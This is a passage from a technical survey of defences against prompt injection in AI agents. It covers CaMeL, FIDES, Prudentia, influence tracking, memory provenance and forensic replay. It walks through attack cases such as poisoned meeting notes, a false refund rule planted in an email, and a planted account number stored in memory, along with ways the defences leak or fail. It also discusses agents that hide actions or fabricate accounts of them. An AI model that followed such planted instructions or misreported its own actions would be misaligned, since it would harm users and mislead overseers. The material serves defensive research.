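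Fixing the list of calls doesn't protect their arguments either. In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting, and the agent looks up Bob's address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address. Willison acknowledges that his original pattern did not prevent this.

CaMeL therefore attaches a capability to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes a capability as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter passes these records on to new values and checks them before each call. The record for Bob's address still lists the meeting notes as its source, so a policy can block the email or require the user to confirm the address. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies.

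CaMeL also tracks conditions in the program. If the program sends "Please call us" only when a balance is above £10,000, the interpreter treats the call as dependent on the balance and blocks it. Garby and colleagues found that this protection misses information revealed when a variable stays unchanged, because CaMeL makes a variable's label more restrictive only when the program changes the variable. The table traces a program with two public variables, *a* and *b*.

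| Step | Balance above £10,000 | Balance of £10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Set *a* and *b* to "yes" | Both public | Both public |
| If the balance is above £10,000, set *a* to "no" | *a* is "no" and secret | *a* is "yes" and public |
| If *a* is "yes", set *b* to "no" | *b* is "yes" and public | *b* is "no" and public |
| If *b* is "yes", send the message | Message sent | No message |

The value of *b* now reveals whether the balance is above £10,000, but its label is public in both cases, so the interpreter allows the message.

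An outsider would struggle to exploit this gap if the main model wrote the program from the user's request alone. But CaMeL has the model correct the program after an error, and the error message may depend on outside data. CaMeL censors these messages to limit the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee. Repeated attempts can also leak a secret, because whether the policy blocks each attempt may reveal another bit of it.

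### The tasks each design can do

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. The calls can use variables to pass along data the agent hasn't seen. In a data-dependent task, the agent must learn something about the data before it can choose the right calls.

| Task | Type | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
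| Forward the latest three emails to a colleague | Data-independent | Passes the emails in a variable | Passes the emails in a variable |
| Summarise the emails and send the summary | Data-independent, but needs an isolated model | The isolated model writes the summary | The isolated model writes the summary |
| Create an event if an email requests a meeting | Data-dependent, with few possible outcomes | The main model reads a yes-or-no answer and then decides | The program includes the condition from the start |
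| Do everything on a to-do list in an email | Data-dependent and open-ended | The main model can read the list, but the policy may refuse the calls that follow | The main model would have to anticipate every kind of item |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper that builds on FIDES, says that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results, whereas the main model in FIDES can inspect them, but doing so restricts its later actions. The text of CaMeL's program cannot depend on tool results, but the program can include conditions that determine which of its calls run. CaMeL can therefore also restrict actions, because it may refuse a call inside a condition on untrusted data.

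The mix of task types also differs between settings. Costa and colleagues classified the 97 legitimate tasks in AgentDojo by hand: 26 are data-independent without an isolated model, 51 are data-independent only with one, and 20 are data-dependent. Only 5% of the office tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. An agent that performs well with email may therefore do much worse with banking.

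### The 2025 results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. Costa and colleagues used an attack that names the available tools, and averaged their results over five runs. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged were scored wrongly by the benchmark or weren't real attacks. The utility figures come from runs without attacks. The last column gives each setting equal weight.

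| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Under the same kind of enforcement, FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks, compared with about 42% for the basic agent. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's advantage under enforcement was 16%. Compared with the unprotected basic agent, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks.

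Some of that loss comes from the variables, which GPT-4o often used incorrectly. With checks off, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o, but only 6.3% fewer with o1. A better model can therefore avoid much of this part of the loss, but it can't complete tasks that the policy forbids, such as reading an untrusted file and following its instructions to make a payment.

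FIDES's advantage did not extend to the travel tasks. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so turning on the checks did not reduce the basic agent's utility. GPT-4o handled variables poorly, which lowered FIDES's utility. With o1, FIDES's utility in travel rose from 41% to 68%.

No attacks succeeded, but this result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a real operator doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. The policy ignores wording, so rewording an attack would not defeat it, but an attacker who could write to a field labelled as trusted would get past it. The researchers also left the limited output types switched off, so these results don't test them.

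CaMeL's developers wrote that their system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks in that evaluation still counted as successful. In one, the agent made a payment requested by a document, a kind of attack that CaMeL's developers say it is not meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

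Both designs make extra queries to an isolated model. Costa and colleagues, who had not optimised FIDES for efficiency, note that these queries increase delay and token use. In tests by Li and colleagues, CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

### Tests of CaMeL with newer models

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. They compared it with Randori, an agent of similar design written in their own programming language. Some CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so the table counts only completed runs.

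| System | Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | On | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |

CaMeL's policy checks stopped every attack but nearly halved its utility. The size of the loss is uncertain because the evaluation used only 16 different tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the 37.5% figure is about ±27 percentage points.

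In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. Writing the program in advance generally prevents such attacks without any policy, so only the other 47 pairs properly test the labels.

Randori completed more tasks because its main model can decide in advance to trust certain outside data, a step called endorsement. Randori also tests its program on simulated data until it works, so errors caused by real data never reach the main model. In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori would have blocked these attacks, but it could not have completed the user's tasks.

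*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL in all four AgentDojo settings with GPT-5.2. The benchmark's ordinary attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without an additional defence, so they were a weak test of CaMeL.

The researchers therefore added 108 attacks that disguise an outsider's text as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, instead of giving the agent an instruction. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies. Normal policies reduced CaMeL's rate only to 23.1%, because a bug removed the labels when the isolated model extracted values from tool results. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

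CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks conditions, stopped all 108 attacks but completed 36.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The researchers had extended the policies to cover answers to the user, which may have contributed to the lower completion rate.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. The later banking tests give reason to doubt this. GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 both completed 37.5% of tasks with checks on and far more with checks off, which suggests that the policies limited the agents more than weak planning did.

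### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with an unprotected agent are unfair to label tracking. Many agents ask a person before every consequential action, while an agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when a call fails the policy check. The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need on AgentDojo.

The agent Prudentia adds two features to FIDES. Its main model knows the policies and the label of its context, so it can plan to avoid refusals. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that follows. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. The table shows results with OpenAI's o3-mini. Prudentia's approval count is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

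| Agent | Approvals needed across successful tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, while Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

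Prudentia also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, without asking for approval. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of the attacks diverted an unprotected agent, depending on the model and website. The legitimate tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones. Endorsement makes that assumption more important. If a user endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction, the instruction enters the context as trusted data, and the trusted-action policy will then allow the calls it leads to.

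## Can influence be tracked through the language model and its memory?

FIDES and CaMeL avoid much of the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. Once a model has read such text, no label can track its influence exactly. An analyst can write a labelling rule for each operation in an ordinary program because the code defines what the operation does with its inputs, but no code defines what a language model does with an email. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model call as a boundary that existing program analysis cannot cross. Values enter a prompt, go through opaque processing, and come out as code, database queries or text.

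### Too many labels or too few

The basic rule of giving each output the labels of the whole context is sound, meaning it never drops a label that belongs there. But it also causes label creep, the build-up of restrictions that stopped Costa and colleagues' basic agent from completing most of the Slack tasks. DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University group, calls this "taint explosion" and says it happens because any word a model reads can influence any word it writes.

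The opposite approach copies a label only when the output repeats text from the source. This needs no model call, but it misses anything the model rewords. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, a web page contains a hidden instruction to paraphrase a confidential patient note in a research memo. The memo reveals the patient's lung cancer and treatment without quoting the note.

Text matching also fails when a source affects only the agent's choice of tool. Suppose a support agent has one tool that refunds an order and another that sends it to a human reviewer. Both take only an order number. An employee writes, "Deal with the complaint about order 58213." In an email, the customer complains of a late delivery and adds, "Late orders are refunded without review." The company has no such rule, but the agent acts on this claim and calls the refund tool with 58213. If the email had contained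 only the complaint, the agent would have sent the order to the reviewer.

The order number appears in the employee's request and not in the email, so a check on the arguments allows the call, even though the agent chose the tool because of an outsider's sentence. Garby and colleagues note that tracking data but not choices protects least where data and control are interchangeable, as in this email.

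### Ways to estimate influence

Researchers have tried several methods that drop some labels without relying on matching text. These methods differ in the errors they make and in how much they delay a call.

| Method | Possible error | Extra model calls | Fast enough to block a call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the output from trusted inputs alone | The new output may be worse than the original | About two if data is either trusted or untrusted; possibly thousands if every document has its own label | Yes, with few labels |
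| Run the step again with one source removed | Mistakes chance variation for influence; misses sources that duplicate each other | One per source, multiplied by the number of repeats | Only for rare, important calls |
| Ask another model | Can miss influence or see it where there is none; hostile text may mislead the model | One per call or per source | Usually |
| Read signals inside the model | A weak signal does not rule out influence | Few or none, but the operator needs access to the model's internals or an open model as a stand-in | Possibly |

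### Regenerating an output from fewer sources

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a part of the context that would have been sufficient:

1. The model answers the request x using the full context C. Call its answer y.
2. For each less restrictive label, the harness selects the documents that this label permits, C′, and measures how well the model would have predicted y from them.
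3. If the prediction is almost as good, the harness runs the model again on C′ alone and returns the new answer with the less restrictive label.

Step 2 uses perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model. The condition is

perplexity(y | x, C′) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ

where λ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, the value in the agent tests, the harness would accept a rise from 1.3 to 1.4 but not a rise to 1.9.

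The rerun in step 3 makes the method safe because the new answer cannot contain anything from documents the model did not receive, even if the score in step 2 is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it. However, the decision to use the new answer still depends on the full context. If the removed document is secret, an outsider who can tell whether the harness relabelled the answer may learn something about that document. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also add distracting text that stops the harness from ever improving a label.

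The researchers tested the method on Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. In 20 conversations where an agent could have answered from trusted search results alone, the harness improved the label in 17 cases with the 7-billion-parameter model and 19 with the 70-billion-parameter model. On questions about news articles, the harness with the smaller model improved the label in only 57% of the cases where this was possible, and 23% of those improvements left out a source that the answer needed. The regenerated answers were still safe to use as trusted data, but they could be incomplete. These percentages may not carry over to current agents, because the agent test was small, the researchers wrote its conversations by hand, and the models date from 2023.

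In the honest Project X run, the harness could regenerate the recipient from the user's request and the staff directory, and label it trusted. The summary depends on the emails, so the harness would have to generate the recipient and the body separately. The method doesn't help with the refund. Without the customer's email the agent has no complaint to deal with, so the refund call keeps its untrusted label and the policy determines whether it runs.

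The amount of computation depends largely on the number of labels. With two labels, the harness needs one extra pass to score the answer and another to regenerate it. A test with 14 documents, each with its own label, had 16,384 possible combinations, although the search usually checks only some of them. If the operator already knows that an output must be trusted, the harness can skip the search and give the model only trusted documents.

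### Running a step again without a source

Another test replaces one source with neutral text and runs the step again. If the agent chooses a different tool or different arguments, the source influenced the original call. The test compares only proposed calls, so the harness does not have to execute them.

As with the purchasing agent's paired runs, a single difference may be due to chance. If an agent chooses the refund tool in 80% of runs with nothing removed from its context, one rerun in five will still differ. Testing five sources with ten repeats each takes 50 model calls, which may be acceptable before a large payment but not before every search.

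Removing sources one at a time also misses duplicates. If two emails contain the same false refund rule, the agent may still issue the refund after either one is removed, so the test would detect no influence from either. The neutral text that replaces a source can itself change the agent's behavior. For example, Cai and colleagues suggest the placeholder "No relevant information found", which might prompt an agent to search again.

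The test also has a further limit: it shows that the agent's choice depends on an email, but not whether the policy permits this. In the refund example, replacing the customer's email would change the agent's choice, but so would replacing an honest email about damaged goods, which the employee wanted the agent to act on. Removing only the sentence about late orders would be more informative, but somebody would have to identify that sentence or rerun the agent without each sentence in turn.

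### Asking a model what mattered

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the agent's own model which documents it used. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this as a baseline. In the test with 14 documents, the 70-billion-parameter model named the right combinations for 12.7% of questions, compared with 85.9% for their own method. In the simpler agent conversations, the baseline improved 80% of the labels, but 11% of those changes dropped a label that the answer needed. Unless the answer is regenerated, each such error leaves untrusted data with a trusted label.

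*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model to judge whether a proposed output is safe to release. Conservative taint tracking first selects every protected record that could have influenced the output. The judge receives those records and the output, and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation might reveal protected information. The check takes one model call and can run before the output leaves the system. The paper uses a model instead of a numerical similarity score because these scores fail on short or restructured outputs. For example, the answer "yes" can reveal a diagnosis without resembling the medical record.

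This judge checks an output for protected information, so it would not flag the refund. A judge could instead predict whether the agent would have issued the refund without the email, but it would have to read the attacker's text, and the false rule might mislead it too.

### Signals inside the model

An operator with access to the model's internals can measure influence more directly. *GIF* (2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each part of the input. In one example, it assigns zero flow to an address in a user's private notes because no information from the address reaches the output. A simpler measure based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, assigns the address 9%.

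*Sightline* (2026) also uses attention to decide which inputs reach an output, and it can use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. It removes about half of the labels from inputs that do not flow to the output, which reduces over-tainting but does not eliminate it.

The two papers disagree about what a low reading proves. *GIF* treats a zero reading as proof that the input did not influence the output, while *Sightline* proves that neither a faint attention reading nor a low sensitivity can establish this. They may differ because *GIF*'s guarantee is local, covering only small changes to the input. An output can be insensitive to small changes in an email and still change completely when an attacker replaces a whole sentence. An operator who wants to remove a label also needs to rule out the effect of these larger changes.

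### How NeuroTaint reconstructs influence

Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint combines several of these ideas. It looks for three kinds of influence: content that reappears in a tool call, possibly reworded; a source that changes the agent's decision without appearing in the call; and either of these across separate sessions. It builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations, and uses the graph to find every untrusted source that could have reached a sensitive call. It then applies up to five tests, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

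1. It searches the arguments for a random code that it added to the source when the agent read it.
2. It measures the longest sequence of text that the source and an argument share. A sequence 15% as long as the shorter text is enough for an alert.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning, and compares them. The usual threshold is a similarity of 0.60, or 0.85 for content retrieved from memory.
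4. It splits a long source into groups of sentences and compares each group, so that one planted paragraph does not get lost in a long page.
5. If none of these finds a match, a language model judges whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source.

Only the last test could catch the refund. Cai and colleagues call its result counterfactual evidence, but their published prompt asks a judge to predict what the agent would do, without rerunning it. The confidence score is also the judge's own estimate. Their main example of an influenced decision is easier to detect than the refund, because the attacker's web address appears in both the poisoned search result and the tool call, where a text match would find it.

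Wang and colleagues class NeuroTaint as post-hoc because it audits completed runs, although they list its role as "enforcement" in one table, which does not fit the design. NeuroTaint does start collecting evidence during the run, since it has to insert the random codes and record memory operations as they happen. The audit averages 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. That might be fast enough to hold back an occasional payment, but Cai and colleagues did not test NeuroTaint as a gate.

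### The results on TaintBench

Existing benchmarks mostly record whether an agent did something unsafe, not whether a particular source influenced it. NeuroTaint and a baseline based on FIDES received identical scores on one of these benchmarks, ToolEmu. Cai and colleagues therefore built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. An untrusted source influences a sensitive call in half of the scenarios but not in the rest. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and ran each scenario five times, and a detection counted if it occurred in at least three runs.

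| Evidence needed to find the influence | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Copied text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning, including reuse across sessions | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| A fragment of a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| A changed decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| **Total** | **200** | **187** | **108** |

NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms in the 200 harmless scenarios, and 92.1% of its alerts were correct. The baseline raised 106 false alarms, flagging harmless scenarios almost as often as harmful ones.

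The baseline probably does not represent FIDES fairly. Within one session, Costa and colleagues' basic rule should produce many false alarms but few misses. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it did not work properly there.

NeuroTaint's false alarms are a better guide to its limits than its overall score. It raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the call concerned the same topic as an untrusted source but didn't draw on it. These scenarios made up only 7% of the harmless cases. If they had made up half, with the other error rates unchanged, only about 65% of alerts would have been correct. An agent that handles emails about a single project all day might face many such cases.

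Cai and colleagues fixed the labels before comparing the two systems, and two of them reviewed every scenario template. But the same team built both the detector and the benchmark, and the frameworks share a set of templates, so the results do not come from 400 independent situations. The paper also mentions a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these were the policies for the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint had an advantage that no operator could reproduce, because operators don't know in advance which runs are harmless.

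With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint flagged only 54.7% of the scenarios designed to contain influence. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger model resisting some attacks before it reached the sensitive call. The labels record each scenario's intended outcome, not what happened in a given run, so the unflagged scenarios include both attacks the model resisted and attacks NeuroTaint missed.

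A language model can also review NeuroTaint's alerts. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and only eight of the 187 correct alerts. GPT-4.1-mini also dismissed every false alarm, but it dismissed 61 correct alerts too. An auditor who uses a model this way should therefore choose a strong one, since a weak one may discard about a third of the correct alerts.

### Influence that lasts for weeks

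Memory can separate a source from its effect by weeks. Suppose that in March an agent reads a web page about a supplier and saves a summary to its memory, including a bank account number that an attacker planted on the page. In April the user asks it to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent finds the summary and puts the account number into the payment call. The trace of the April session contains the user's request, a memory search and the payment, but not the web page. A check that records only which tool supplied the number would record the memory search.

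The origin is preserved only if it stays attached to the memory entry. Wang and colleagues list the information that each memory write should include, and most of it matters in this example.

| Information in the entry | Value in the example | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Source and label | The supplier web page, untrusted | The policy can refuse the account number or ask the user |
| Time of writing | March | The agent can look for newer information |
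| How the agent produced the text | A model's summary | A reader knows that the note may not match the page |
| Supporting evidence | The passage with the account number | An auditor can check the number even if the page has changed |
| Update history | The previous account number | The user can see that the number changed, and restore the old one |

NeuroTaint stores the label next to the remembered text and saves its whole graph at the end of each session. When the agent retrieves the text, NeuroTaint restores the label, but it applies its tests only when the agent attempts a sensitive call. If several agents share a memory, an agent without access to the saved graph can still read the label next to the text. The label also has to survive edits. If the agent merges the supplier note with a trusted one and keeps only the newer label, the planted number will be treated as trusted.

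For continuous tracing, Wang and colleagues also recommend recording each retrieval, along with the query that caused it and the claims, calls and later memories that drew on the result. If somebody discovers in May that the web page was malicious, the operator can find the payment and any notes derived from the false number without having to discard the entire memory.

*SPA* (2026) applies preventive label tracking to agents that keep state between requests. Each new plan starts with the labels of the stored data. *SPA* treats answers to the user more leniently than tool calls, removing only the items that break the policy, because displaying text has no outside effect.

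The sound rule is even more restrictive over months than within one run. If an agent has updated a customer profile from a hundred web pages, the profile stays untrusted until somebody confirms its contents. Siddiqui and colleagues' method partly solves this problem. If the user adds a trusted note confirming the supplier's account number, the harness can regenerate the payment call from that note alone and drop the untrusted label.

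### Measurements of memory defences

TaintBench includes 30 scenarios in which influence crosses from one session or agent to another. NeuroTaint found 28 and the FIDES baseline found five. The baseline lost its labels at the end of each session, so the gap mainly shows the value of storing provenance at all. FIDES could in principle trace influence across sessions if the memory kept its labels. NeuroTaint's weakest result was with Mem0, a widely used memory system, where it missed three of the ten scenarios with influence. These figures measure detection after the event and do not measure how many harmful actions a memory defence would prevent.

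In their survey, Wang and colleagues compared seven memory systems, including Mem0 and MemGPT. All seven at least partly supported tracing what the agent wrote and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicting entries or checked memories against their evidence. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary memory benchmarks contain no attacks. These benchmarks measure whether an agent remembers correctly, which can hide the effect of a defence. If a poisoned entry affects five of 1,000 questions, a perfect defence raises accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A better test would plant known entries, let the agent use its memory in later sessions, and count how many of the resulting calls the defence traces to the right source or stops.

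## What can be reconstructed after a run?

Suppose no check stopped the hijacked Project X email, and the private message has reached the outsider. An investigator cannot reverse that, but may still be able to find out why the agent sent it. The investigation has five steps, and each supports a different kind of claim:

1. The investigator puts the recorded events in order. This shows what happened and when.
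2. They match each tool call with its result. This shows what information came back before the agent's next step.
3. They build a dependency graph, which connects each result to the later calls that seem to have used it.
4. They follow the graph backwards from the harmful call. This gives a list of possible sources, but it doesn't show which of them influenced the agent.
5. They test the explanation, for example by running the agent again without a suspected source. If the agent then consistently behaves differently, the source mattered.

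The investigator's access limits how many of these steps are possible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares three positions. A company that runs an agent on another firm's model typically has the prompts, logs and tool calls, but not the model's weights or training data. The model's owner can also examine the weights and training data. An outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs, and needs the provider's cooperation to get more. The five steps assume the access of the company that runs the agent.

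### From a log to a dependency graph

Most logs list events in the order they happened, which can hide how they are connected. Two neighbouring calls may have nothing to do with each other, while a third reuses a file from twenty steps earlier. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, present a prototype that builds dependency graphs from such logs. Each graph contains the tool calls and the data that went into or came out of them. AgentTrails builds it in four steps:

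1. It extracts identifiers from every result, such as file names, web addresses and storage numbers.
2. It adds a link when a later call refers to one of these identifiers.
3. It stores weaker matches, such as shared search terms or column names, as candidates.
4. A language model proposes changes to the draft graph. The software accepts only changes that refer to existing items, respect the order of events and fit the graph's format.

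The rule in step 2 is

K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅, with j < i

where K(eⱼ) is the set of identifiers for an item that call j produced, and refs(cᵢ) is the set of references in the arguments of call i. In words, the two sets must overlap, and the item must come from an earlier call. The graph keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes distinguishable, so an auditor can ignore the less certain links. Even an exact match is an inference, because the agent could have taken the same file name from the user's request.

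Wu and colleagues demonstrate AgentTrails on a physics problem about a hydrogen atom. The graph shows that several physical constants feed into one intermediate result, which the agent uses in two energy calculations. A reader of the log would have to work this out from tool results scattered through the run. They also compare three runs of a genetics task and find that the lower-scoring runs contain extra calls off the main data path.

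These examples show what the graphs are useful for, but not how accurate they are. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces, but so far report only that preliminary results are "promising". An investigator therefore can't tell how many real links a graph is likely to miss or how many of its links are false.

Other systems collect more of this information while the agent works. Wang and colleagues cite AgentOps as an example of a system that records execution events for monitoring. PROV-AGENT also records relations between events. It extends W3C's PROV vocabulary to cover agents, and *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as placing prompts, model calls, agent actions and data in one provenance structure. PROV-AGENT can record directly which call produced a file, but the operator has to install it before the incident. The links AgentTrails finds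 can be less certain, but it works on logs from agents that nobody had instrumented.

### Why a more detailed log does not reveal causes

Even a log of every word the model read and wrote records only the run that happened, so it can't show what the agent would have done if it hadn't read a particular email.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent investigating a database failure. In one run, the agent checks a network component called the listener because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer. In another, it makes the same check because it noticed "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls and results are identical. To tell the runs apart, an investigator could remove "TNS" from the message and rerun the step. The agent working layer by layer would probably still check the listener, but the other might not.

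Tracking during the run can sometimes show where an argument's value came from without a rerun. For example, if FIDES filled in the argument from a stored variable, its record shows the exact source. But if the main model wrote the value after reading the text, the record shows only that the text may have influenced it.

### Comparing the agent's account with its actions

An investigator could also read the agent's own explanation. Vispute and Kadam propose the Agent Execution Record, in which the agent writes down the purpose of each step, what it concluded from the result, and how that conclusion changed its plan. Operators could search these fields across thousands of runs, for instance to see how often an agent changes its plan after the first step.

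These explanations are the agent's own statements, and Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may invent a plausible reason after making a decision. Explanation style also varies between model families, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more accurate.

Vispute and Kadam describe a way to check an agent's account of its actions after a run. Three recorders operate independently of the agent. One sits between the agent and its MCP servers, one logs shell commands, and one watches for changes to files. A program then compares their logs with the agent's account. An intercepted call that the agent didn't report is a hidden action, and a reported call with no intercepted counterpart may be a fabrication. The program also compares tool names and inputs, so it would detect the mismatch if an agent reported a search in Montreal but had requested data from Ashburn. It combines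 these comparisons into a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

The score measures whether the agent reported its actions correctly, not whether it gave its real reasons for them. In the hijacked Project X run, the agent could report the tool, recipient and body correctly, claim that the address belonged to the user's manager, and still receive a perfect score.

The recorders and the score are proposals with little evidence so far. Vispute and Kadam describe a reference implementation and a preliminary deployment on one fault-diagnosis agent, but they report no fidelity scores. They plan to measure how closely reported and intercepted calls agree, and to have experts rate the stated purpose of 50 randomly chosen steps.

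### What OpenClaw leaves on a computer

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. OpenClaw takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run shell commands, control a browser and send emails. To their knowledge, this was the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

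Researchers read OpenClaw's source code to find out where it might store data, then installed it on a virtual Linux machine. They carried out one action at a time and copied the disk after each. By comparing consecutive copies, they could see which files each action had created, changed, renamed or deleted.

| Artefact | What it shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning that the model's provider returned | They do not contain the full context that the model received |
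| Configuration files and their backups | The model, permissions and communication channels | They give only an approximate picture of a past moment |
| Memory files | What the agent had stored about the user and earlier work | The user may have edited them since |
| Schedules and their run histories | Actions that began without a new message from the user | Some of these actions appear in separate transcripts |
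| Runtime logs | The start and end of runs and tool calls | OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours |

The transcripts provide the most information about a run. Every tool call has an identifier that also appears in its result, so an investigator can match the two exactly. If the agent read or edited a memory file with its own tools, the transcript may also contain the file's earlier contents.

The transcripts can mislead, however. When OpenClaw delegates work to a subagent, the main agent's instructions appear in the subagent's transcript as messages from the user. Someone who read only that transcript could blame a person for a request they never made. Transcripts can also include reasoning and tool results that OpenClaw did not display, so they don't prove what the user knew at the time.

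Once the investigator has traced an action back as far as possible, Gruber and Hilgert suggest placing it in one of four classes:

- directly instructed by the user
- derived from an ambiguous instruction
- autonomously initiated by the agent
- indeterminate

The paper describes this classification as interpretation and doesn't test whether two investigators would classify the same action the same way. The hijacked Project X email also fits the classes poorly, because the user didn't ask for it, their instruction wasn't ambiguous, and the agent didn't come up with the idea itself. An investigation into prompt injection needs another class for actions that follow instructions in outside content.

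Gruber and Hilgert identify three limits on even a careful reconstruction. The investigator sees only part of the model's reasoning, because providers such as Anthropic and Google return summaries instead of the full text. OpenClaw does not save the exact context it sent to the model, and its memory and settings may have changed since the run. The same inputs can also lead to different actions, so even a complete set of inputs may leave more than one possible explanation. The study covers one version of OpenClaw, which changes quickly, on one operating system, and it leaves out network traffic and the computer's working memory.

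### Running the agent again

In a replay, the investigator restores the agent to an earlier point, changes something and lets it continue. They have to use simulated tools, or the agent might repeat a real action, such as sending a private email. They also have to allow for the agent behaving differently even if they change nothing.

Gruber and Hilgert found that they could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs. A request for a reminder could lead it either to create a scheduled task or to edit a file of regular duties. They attribute such differences to three causes:

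- The model samples its output at random.
- The harness assembles the context from files that change over time.
- Outside services return different results at different times.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers sometimes update a model without telling anyone, which makes an earlier run impossible to reproduce.

An investigator can remove the effect of outside services by giving the agent the tool results from the original run. Vispute and Kadam call this mock replay and propose it for testing a new model or prompt on past cases. It works well until the agent makes a new call, which has no recorded result, so the investigator has to stop or invent one. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed contexts are good enough for later analysis.

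Even with recorded results, random sampling can change what the agent does, so the investigator has to repeat the run many times both with and without the outsider's email. If the agent sends the private email in 14 of 20 reruns with the outsider's email and in none of 20 without it, that is strong evidence that the outsider's email influenced the agent.

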